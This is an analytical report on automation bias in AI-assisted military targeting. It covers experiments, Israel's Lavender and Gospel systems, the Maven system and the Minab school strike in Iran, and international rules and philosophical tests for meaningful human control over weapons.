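The evidence people could see probably explains much of the remaining difference. People who could compare an aircraft with a guide had a reason to keep a correct answer, while people trying to remember a symbol had only a fading memory to rely on. The cadets, who could see the evidence and had the skill to use it, followed wrong advice least. Within the survey, people also changed their answers more in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft.

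The effect of time pressure is harder to separate from the effect of limited evidence. Survey participants had only seven or ten seconds for their first answer. In the robot experiment, people could think for as long as they liked, but only after the photographs had flashed past, and they could not look at the symbols again. More time should therefore help an analyst mainly when she can still examine the evidence.

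The credibility of the advice also mattered, but people judged it from appearances. The robot and the survey's algorithm were each right only half the time, so neither deserved any trust. Participants could not discover this because nobody told them during the real rounds whether their answers were correct. They had to rely on descriptions such as "extensive testing and training" or on a robot's confident manner. The Israeli personnel worked with a copy of a real system and may have brought their own opinions of such software, good or bad.

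High stakes seem to make people more cautious about killing on a machine's advice. The Israeli personnel hesitated most when many civilians were at risk, and participants in the robot experiment were slower to abandon the answer "civilian". But this caution did not protect those participants from bad advice in general. Most of them followed the robot's random advice even though the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike.

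The evidence that automation bias causes errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that algorithm aversion does. Two of the studies counted cases in which people followed advice known to be wrong, and both found some. Most of the aversion measured at West Point probably came from people who were right from the start, and the Israeli study compared approval rates, not mistakes. The Israeli result is still good evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to a machine simply because it is a machine.

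### Conditions nobody has tested

In the robot experiment and the aircraft tests, people made at most a dozen decisions in one sitting. The typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes. Real target analysts may use the same software every day for months, and it will probably be right far more than half of the time, because people would otherwise stop using it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, much as in the 1993 flight simulation. Analysts who have relied on an algorithm all year may therefore have a higher error rate than the 8 percent found among cadets who had just started using one.

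Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments also had an unusual advantage, because they gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst with a machine-made target list sees the software's answer first, so she may never form a view of her own that the advice could contradict.

None of these experiments tested omission errors in targeting. The cadets could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice, so Kahn and colleagues could not observe what happened when the software gave none. In the Berlin experiments on a simulated industrial process, training against one kind of failure did little to protect against the other, so the people who dealt well with a wrong label might not notice a missing one.

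Participants also made their decisions alone. In a real strike, an analyst may pass the software's label to a colleague, who may mistake it for the analyst's own judgment. The experiments on pairs suggest that people reviewing the same feed would also put less effort into checking the label than they would alone, but no experiment has tested groups that share a video and an AI adviser and decide together about a target.

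In a better test, trained analysts would review recorded video for several weeks with software recommendations that were mostly correct. The researchers would insert a few wrong labels and remove a few warnings. Some analysts would work alone and others in teams, and some would see the video before the software's labels. The researchers would count how many wrong targets the analysts approved and how many right ones they refused under each arrangement. An army that already uses such software has the recordings and analysts to run this test.

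## Approval of machine-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

Israel used software to produce long lists of targets in Gaza after October 2023, and the United States did the same for its war with Iran in 2026. Neither military has published how many of the software's mistakes its reviewers caught. Most details come from soldiers and officials who spoke anonymously. Official statements are short and describe the rules more than the practice.

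### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's two best-known targeting systems, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender, are decision-support systems. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes how Israeli intelligence uses them. It draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

The Israeli military had long kept a "target bank" of coordinates. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer also had to validate it, and the process was slow. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that a new system produced 100 a day.

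Gospel mainly finds places. It searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social media, and gives the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vets each recommendation. If it passes, a senior officer adds it to the target bank.

Lavender gives each person a score for how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the score, and so can frequent changes of phone number or address. A change of address is weak evidence in a war that drives people from their homes, just as driving a white Corolla is weak evidence in Kabul, where the car is common.

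Once Lavender had flagged a man, someone still had to decide whether he really was a militant, where he was and how many other people a strike would kill. Software helped with much of this too. Soldiers obtained live photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to match them to the men on the list. The matches seemed accurate, but they showed only that the right man was at home, and some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the men were still active members.

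One soldier described a program that estimated how many civilians remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 percent or less, the building showed green, and a commander could consider bombing it. The soldier objected that the count left out children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. If half of the people still there had no working phone, buildings in a half-full district would have shown green.

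### Twenty seconds

The figure of 20 seconds comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The investigation relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, according to The Conversation. The sources said the Lavender system had marked about 37,000 people (Fortune, 2024).

The sources said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. According to Longreads' (2024) summary of the report, the army did not require officers to check why the software had selected someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) said they spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

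The check consisted mostly of confirming that the target was male, on the assumption that any woman on the list was a mistake. The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent, and many of its errors would pass this check. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) cites a person with the same name as a Hamas member and a person who had inherited someone's phone number. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the 10 percent figure, which in turn depends on whom the army counted as a militant.

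Another source, identified as B., said that people spent "just a few seconds" verifying a target. According to Common Dreams, B. added that "at first, we did checks", which suggests that officers checked more carefully at the start. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 quotes B. describing superiors who shouted for more targets.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender* reports. The IDF also said its analysts must examine each target independently, according to The Conversation. An intelligence official later told the Washington Post that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation. In a statement to the Post, the IDF called claims that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark" and said the tools had made targeting more accurate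 and reduced harm to civilians.

The IDF's account is partly compatible with the officers' testimony, since an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still signed off on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts "at least partially consonant" and asks whether anyone did a second analysis after the software's first. The IDF says its rules require one, but the officers say it often didn't happen.

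The two sides contradict each other on what Lavender is. Three people told the Post that it scores people by their likelihood of being militants, which a plain database would not do. The evidence for the 20-second figure is weaker. The Guardian published a similar account, but it used the same sources as +972, so its report is not independent confirmation.

### Fewer sources and higher limits

The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock at the targeting centre and took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. Twenty-second reviews were therefore not the norm everywhere, although the officers who gave that figure may have been describing a different unit or a later step.

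The Post's sources did confirm that the army lowered its standards. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a prediction by Lavender, and the army reduced this to one when the war began. One person said that at times the only required check was that the target was male. A soldier said that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

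The army also seems to have accepted many more civilian deaths per strike. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told the Post that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, says that in this war the limit rose to about 15 civilians for a low-level militant, and the New York Times reported a limit of 20. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* had already described looser limits in the war's early weeks. The IDF says its assessments follow the law of armed conflict.

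Some researchers read this as evidence that the limits set by commanders mattered more than officers' haste. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Post that the IDF appeared to have lowered its threshold for civilian casualties. He said the software's speed and questionable accuracy also added to the deaths.

Simple arithmetic supports the emphasis on limits. Suppose that 100 strikes on homes each kill five bystanders as well as the target, and that 10 of the targets are innocent. The strikes kill 510 civilians. Reviewers who caught every wrong target would save 60 of them, but a limit that halved the number of bystanders killed per strike would save 250. Perfect review would save more lives than the stricter limit only if over 40 percent of the targets were wrong. (The numbers are invented, apart from the 10 percent.)

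The limits are hard to separate from the software, though. Some people told the Post that automation made the higher limits possible because it could produce so many targets, including low-level militants whom analysts previously wouldn't have had time to find.

Senior commanders might have been more careful with Lavender's targets if they had been able to identify them. Analysts could click through to the data behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said.

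### How many hours a proper review needs

The reported figures allow an estimate of how much work the short reviews saved. Total reviewer-hours equal the number of targets multiplied by the time spent on each.

| List | At 20 seconds per target | At 20 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets (a day's output, according to Kohavi) | 33 minutes | 33 hours |
| 1,000 targets (about what US forces hit in the first day of the Iran war) | 5.6 hours | 333 hours |
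| 37,000 people (Lavender's reported list) | 206 hours | 12,333 hours |

Twelve thousand hours of review amounts to about 1,540 eight-hour shifts. The targeting centre's 300 soldiers could have done the work in a little over five days if they had done nothing else, and half of them could have done it in about ten. Four or five reviewers would have been enough for Kohavi's 100 targets a day.

This estimate understates the work because it covers only one review of each name, and somebody also has to check who is in the building shortly before a strike. Twenty minutes per name may also be too short. At five hours per name, the longest time the Post reports, the list would have kept all 300 soldiers busy for 77 days. Reviewers also needed to understand Arabic, and Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that developed much of the software, had cut its Arabic specialists.

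Still, the estimate casts doubt on one officer's claim that there was too little time during the war to build a careful case against every target. An officer who approves 60 names a day at 20 seconds each spends 20 minutes a day on approvals. At five minutes each, the same names would have taken five hours, which fits into a shift unless other duties fill it. The army decided how many people did this work and how quickly it wanted the targets.

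The extra time would probably have been worth spending. If one name in ten is wrong and a 20-minute check exposes half (an invented figure) of the wrong ones, reviewers would need 20 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 400 minutes, or less than seven hours, to find one person whom the army would otherwise have attacked by mistake.

### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and lets military staff plan strikes in one program. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven also takes in output from large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons.

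*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) draws on Bloomberg reporters' interviews with officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation of the Iran campaign's worst known mistake. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and work out how each one served the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in several minutes with Maven.

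Maven thus shortened the preparation of the target list, but faster preparation does not speed up the review that analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally carry out afterward. More targets reach them sooner, so their checks become the slowest step. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, had complained of this "human bottleneck" in a book he published under a pen name. +972 Magazine argues that rapid target generation creates a need for rapid authorization.

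In Iran, the pressure came from the attack plan as well as the software. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalize each target.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans approved the targets, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Like the IDF's statement about officers signing off, this leaves unclear how long those people had to decide and what they looked at.

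### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Nine months later, the Spanish news agency EFE counted 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic among the dead (*Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque*, ABC Color, 2026). Bloomberg reports that at least 123 children were killed.

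The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had an official website, according to Stewart and Ali in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*.

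People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026) that U.S. Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. If the walls were finished by 2017, the data had been wrong for at least eight years before the strike.

One American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. Similarly, in Uruzgan, a screener typed that the vehicles were leaving, but nobody passed this on to the commander.

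According to Bloomberg's sources, no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, partly because of cuts to the specialists' programme and partly because planners chose not to involve those who remained. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. They included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, but the officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

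The claims about the strike rest on evidence of very different quality:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The school was visibly separate from the base by 2017 | Satellite images |
| American missiles hit it | Unnamed US officials; a UN investigation; Cooper linked the impact to a US attack in testimony to Congress in May |
| The coordinates came from outdated data | Unnamed people briefed on the preliminary findings |
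| Staff bypassed warnings that the data were old | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| Maven processed the site, which became a recommended first-day target | Unnamed people involved in the investigation |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | The judgment of unnamed officials involved in the investigation |
| The school would have been spared without AI | Inference, with no direct evidence |

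### Whether AI played a part

Semafor's sources blame people for the strike, because the wrong entry came from a database that people maintained. Semafor adds that reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite photographs with older ones. None of the published accounts describes an AI program mistaking the school for a barracks. Staff using paper maps and the same database could have made the same error.

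Bloomberg's sources nevertheless blame over-reliance on AI for part of what happened. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If they looked less closely because the software flagged nothing, they made an omission error. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

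The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said the military ignored these warnings for "expediency".

Both accounts can be true if the warnings appeared in one program and the staff who trusted Maven worked in another, or if the people who dismissed the warnings never told those who reviewed the target later. If everyone saw the same warnings, it is hard to understand how anyone could have been reassured by the absence of a warning from Maven.

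Having many reviewers did little to help because so many of them seem to have relied on the same record. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard will judge it as a military target, and a launch crew has even less reason to question it. A recent photograph or a search for the address would have given reviewers independent evidence, as it might have for the aid group's office in Kabul. At 20 minutes per target, 42 people could have checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift.

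Palantir has since added functions to Maven that search the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have already caught some anomalies. They may prevent another strike like this one, but staff will also have more reason to treat the absence of a warning as proof that someone has checked the data.

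### The unpublished investigation

In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would investigate the strike and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections. In late November, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

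The House version of the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days after it is finished. The Pentagon could delay that deadline for as long as it says the investigation is still under way.

The most detailed public findings therefore come from outside the American government. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The finding does not establish what part Maven played.

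### Three failures that look alike

Three hypothetical analysts each approve the same wrong target, a family's house, after 20 seconds, and their log entries look the same. The first has time and the full file, but she trusts the software's score. The second would like to read the file, but his commander wants 200 more targets by noon. The third has time and doubts the score, but her orders are to confirm only that the target is male, and her commander knows that one target in ten is wrong.

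They would respond differently to a change in their work:

| Why the analyst approves | With 20 minutes per target | After learning that one target in ten is wrong | With an order to find a second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| She defers to the software | Probably approves anyway | May start to check | Has to look, but may read the evidence in the software's favour |
| He has no time | Catches more errors | Can do little about it | Falls behind or cuts corners |
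| Policy accepts the error | Has no duty to use the time | Her commander already knew | Catches more errors |

The testimony about Gaza suggests that policy was the main reason for approvals in 20 seconds. The officers said that the army knew of the software's errors, lowered the number of sources it required and dropped any duty to examine the raw intelligence. One of them said that commanders did not want to spend time on junior militants and were willing to accept the software's margin of error. The *Black Box Warfare* experiments also suggest that a general habit of deferring to machines is a poor explanation for such quick approvals.

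Officers may still have deferred to the software. B. said that officers did checks at first. They may have grown careless as the software kept seeming right, or they may have stopped because the army no longer asked for checks. If the IDF is correct that its rules always required an independent examination, the officers who approved names in 20 seconds broke those rules, and deference or lack of time becomes a more likely explanation. Even then, commanders who saw one officer approve dozens of names a day could have asked how carefully that officer was checking.

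Accounts of the Minab case include some of each failure. Staff who expected Maven to flag old data deferred to it, and the demand for 1,000 targets in a day cut the time for review. If CNN's sources are right, skipping re-verification was closer to a policy of accepting errors, although nobody has suggested that the people who skipped it knew the building was a school. The later reviewers' only mistake may have been believing a consistent but outdated file, much as the Patriot crew in 2003 believed the symbol on their screen.

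To tell these apart, investigators would need to know who dismissed each warning, whether the rules allowed it, and how long each reviewer had the file open. The Pentagon's report may answer some of these questions, since investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

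## What the rules on human control require of reviewers

The two main texts on human control set no minimum time for approving a target and no share of the machine's errors that reviewers must catch. Directive 3000.09 binds the American military. The other text, a set of draft rules on autonomous weapons that governments have discussed in Geneva for more than a decade, so far binds nobody. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed stricter tests, but most had a single operator in mind, and the tests are harder to apply when five people share a decision.

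### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", but the US government explained the word in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on human-machine interaction. The government rejects any fixed standard because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. In its view, a commander exercises judgment in deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, not only at the moment of approval, and need not control the weapon by hand.

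This flexibility makes sense because a Patriot crew with a missile one minute away should not have to follow the same rule as an analyst planning next week's strikes. But a commander who allowed 20-second approvals could argue that 20 seconds was appropriate in the circumstances, because the directive sets no minimum review time.

Its other requirements are more specific. Trained operators must be able to easily understand the interface, see the weapon's status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. Operators and commanders must learn what its autonomous functions can and can't do. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

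These rules might have led to a clearer altitude display on the USS Vincennes and better training for Patriot crews, but they are less useful against complacency. People in the 1993 flight simulation understood their gauges and still stopped looking at them. A better test would be to plant wrong labels during operational trials and count how many the operators approve. The directive permits such a test but does not require that count.

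The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 does not seem to be public yet. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, so legislators could learn of a revision before the public does.

### The automation-bias clause

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

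The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, specifies that states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", the failing that most concerns reviewers. It does not specify which measures, so a government could comply either by adding a slide to a training course or by planting errors in analysts' lists and publishing the share they caught.

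The same draft calls for understandable interfaces and for training in a weapon's capabilities and limits, much as the directive does. Its general standard is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should meet this standard partly by having a human assess the legal obligations, and partly by limiting the target types, area, duration and number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself.

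The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The automation-bias clause probably survived in some form. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. On 3 September, Armenia's delegate welcomed the revised draft's safeguards on bias, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the cuts made after that, and bias is not among them. But the December draft also had a separate clause on bias in data sets, so the words "automation bias" may have been cut while a more general reference to bias stayed.

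Human Rights Watch reports that the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it. These cuts matter to reviewers because an analyst who doesn't know how reliable her software is can't work out how much checking it needs.

The news agency RBC-Ukraine makes a more serious claim, that the American and Russian delegations removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The closest passage in the December draft called for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, but the draft did not require such a check in those words. The claim may refer to that passage or to a later draft. Human Rights Watch does not list such a cut.

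The adopted wording on control may also be weaker than it looks. Human Rights Watch had wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". The chair and Türkiye's delegate both later spoke of "control and human judgment", which leaves open whether a person must exercise the control. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting shortly before adoption, Türkiye stated that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control.

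Even a strong clause would not apply to most of the reviewers in the previous sections, because the experts' text covers lethal *autonomous* weapons. The December draft defines these as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Shortly before the experts adopted the report, the chair distinguished a group of targets that the attackers choose themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. The Pentagon draws a similar line, so a drone that completes its attack on a truck its operator marked would seem to fall outside the text, as would a program that only recommends targets.

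The chair added that whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a Patriot battery would count even while its crew approves every shot, because it has an automatic mode. Lavender and Maven would not count on their own, since neither includes a weapon. The clause on automation bias would therefore cover a crew supervising an automatic battery but not an officer approving names from a list, even though the officer may need it more.

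### Two years to write an instrument

The convention's Review Conference ran from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a protocol to ban some kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict others, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports, and they wanted states to agree on it within a year. About 100 states supported binding rules.

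The experts have a mandate to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and its legal form will be decided after the drafting is complete. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told reporters that this path was "still open; it's not closed", Anews reports. But Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) points out that the rules could end up optional.

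Russia argued in September that existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, and that it had heard no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate called human control an important element of compliance but wanted each state to decide its form, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under that approach, a government could decide that 20 seconds of review is enough.

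The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that the United States also opposes a binding treaty and says existing law is sufficient. It was more accommodating in the talks, though. On 3 September, its delegate praised the chair's draft and said the remaining work was mostly to state the law accurately. Diplomats told the Guardian, in a report relayed by RBC-Ukraine, that the American delegation sought a consensus in November while the Russians deliberately dragged out the talks. According to the same report, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement.

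The Red Cross wants a treaty with two main limits: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that others may attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks or radars, but not a bridge that an army happens to be using (ICRC, 2026). It also wants a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects. One of its reasons is that a fighter who drops his weapon and surrenders gains protection within seconds, and recognising the surrender may require someone to understand a gesture in context.

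If states adopted the Red Cross's limits, a person would have to select every human target, so protecting civilians would depend even more on how well reviewers check each one. The officers who used Lavender approved names one at a time, so their work would have formally met this requirement.

Support for a treaty is broad but falls short of the consensus the convention requires. By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them voting members of the convention. The UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 6 in December 2025 (*Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate for discussion would not settle the open questions. The chair had warned in March that some countries might write a treaty elsewhere if the convention stayed blocked. That would avoid the veto, but the states that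 make and use most of these weapons might not join.

### Informed and conscious decisions

The word "meaningful" does not appear in the December draft. Article 36, a British arms-control group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and several writers have since tried to say what makes control meaningful. Two simplified cases help to compare their answers. In the first, an officer spends 20 seconds on each name in a machine-generated list and checks only that the target is male. In the second, five people divide the work on a strike. An analyst types findings, a coordinator relays them, a pilot describes the scene, a lawyer advises, and a commander approves if none of the others objects.

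Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out three conditions in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015):

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

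The officer with the list makes a conscious decision but not an informed one, because knowing that a target is male is almost no help in judging whether attacking him is lawful. This lack of information matters more than the officer's speed. A pilot who has studied a bunker all day would meet the conditions even if deciding to fire took only two seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a whole minute but would not meet them, because their training and missing communications had left them unable to question the symbol on the screen.

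The conditions are less clear for the five. They refer to "operators" without saying whether one person needs all the information. If the group only needs to have it collectively, the standard is too lenient on the Uruzgan strike, since the lead screener knew that the vehicles were leaving. If every member needs all of it, hardly any large operation could pass. The most workable reading is that the person who gives final approval must have the information, and the others must have a reliable way to get it to that person. On this reading, the Uruzgan strike fails, because the screener's message reached Nevada but not the person who gave final approval.

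### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven start from responsibility instead of the operator's state of mind. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to whole systems of people and machines, and give two conditions for meaningful human control.

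*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For instance, the presence of a family in a targeted house should stop the attack. *Tracing* requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects.

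Tracking is useful here because an army could measure it by giving reviewers a list with known errors. The share of errors they stop would show how far the software and reviewers together respond to the facts. The 20-second check responds well to a target's sex, since it catches women whom the software marked by mistake, but it does not catch a man marked because he shares a militant's name.

The same officer can fail the tracking condition while the strike meets the tracing condition. He may not understand the software, but the commander who set the procedure reportedly knew its error rate and chose to accept it. That commander understood the system well enough to answer for the results. Both conditions must be met, because a procedure can have a responsible person behind it and still let most errors through.

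With five reviewers, tracing is more likely to fail. One person may understand the software, another may know that the data are old, and a third may know that a strike is coming. At Minab, an analyst had logged changes at the school site in a separate system years earlier, while the officers who prepared the attack had an outdated record. Perhaps nobody knew enough to answer for the strike on the school in the full sense that tracing requires. Listing five signatures would not fix this; one reviewer would need the job of finding out what the other four know.

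The philosophers don't say how much a system has to track. Every system misses some facts, even one in which a careful analyst has an hour of video. A threshold would have to be based on something else, such as the harm a wrong approval would do and the time the reviewers have.

### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and longtime campaigner against autonomous weapons, relies more directly on psychology. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), he ranks five ways to divide the work between a person and a program:

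| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's view | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal | Planning a strike without target software |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates about each one | An analyst picking from a list of buildings |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | A Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
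| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable | A Patriot in automatic mode |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | A drone hunting for any fuel truck |

He rejects level 3 because he expects automation bias in people who only have to approve a machine's choice. At level 1, he wants the person to know the situation around the target at the time of the attack, to have time to think, and to be able to call the attack off quickly. The directive is much less demanding and accepts levels 1 to 3 for semi-autonomous weapons.

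The officer with the list is at level 3, and the evidence from Gaza supports Sharkey's worry about that kind of work. But he relies too heavily on the distinction between choosing targets (level 2) and approving them (level 3). An analyst who spends a day deciding whether to approve one recommendation is probably a safer reviewer than one who chooses 100 buildings from a list of 120 in half an hour. West Point cadets who could see an aircraft for themselves followed only about 8 percent of an algorithm's wrong advice. The reviewer's evidence, skill and workload seem to matter at least as much as whether they choose targets or approve them.

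Sharkey's levels also don't account for review by a group. In Uruzgan, people found the vehicles and spent hours thinking about them, without software recommending a target. That looks like level 1 in form, but the commander did not know the situation well enough to meet Sharkey's conditions. For the commander of five reviewers, a colleague's confident report can take the place of the program's recommendation. Somebody else has selected the target and he only has to approve it, so the group may work at level 1 while he works at something like level 3.

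### When a mistake is not a crime

The December draft says that responsibility cannot pass from people to machines and that states must ensure individual accountability. Criminal law makes individual accountability difficult to ensure when a reviewer was merely complacent.

The statute of the International Criminal Court is a useful guide, although neither the United States nor Israel accepts it. Under the statute, attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker intends to make them the target. The general rule in Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge, and defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow "in the ordinary course of events". An analyst who sincerely believes the label "armed" thinks she is approving an attack on a fighter. She therefore lacks the required intent, even if she would have discovered her mistake by opening the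 video.

A careless attack can still be unlawful. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. A state that breaks this rule is responsible for the breach whatever its officers believed. The UN mission used similar words in its finding on Minab. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, but an army that demands 1,000 targets in a day creates some of the circumstances it might later cite as an excuse. Officers can also face military discipline for negligence without being accused of war crimes, as some did after Uruzgan.

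Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is the hard case. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read their own statute more strictly. In the 2014 appeal of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, they took the statute's phrase "in the ordinary course of events" to mean that the consequence must be virtually certain.

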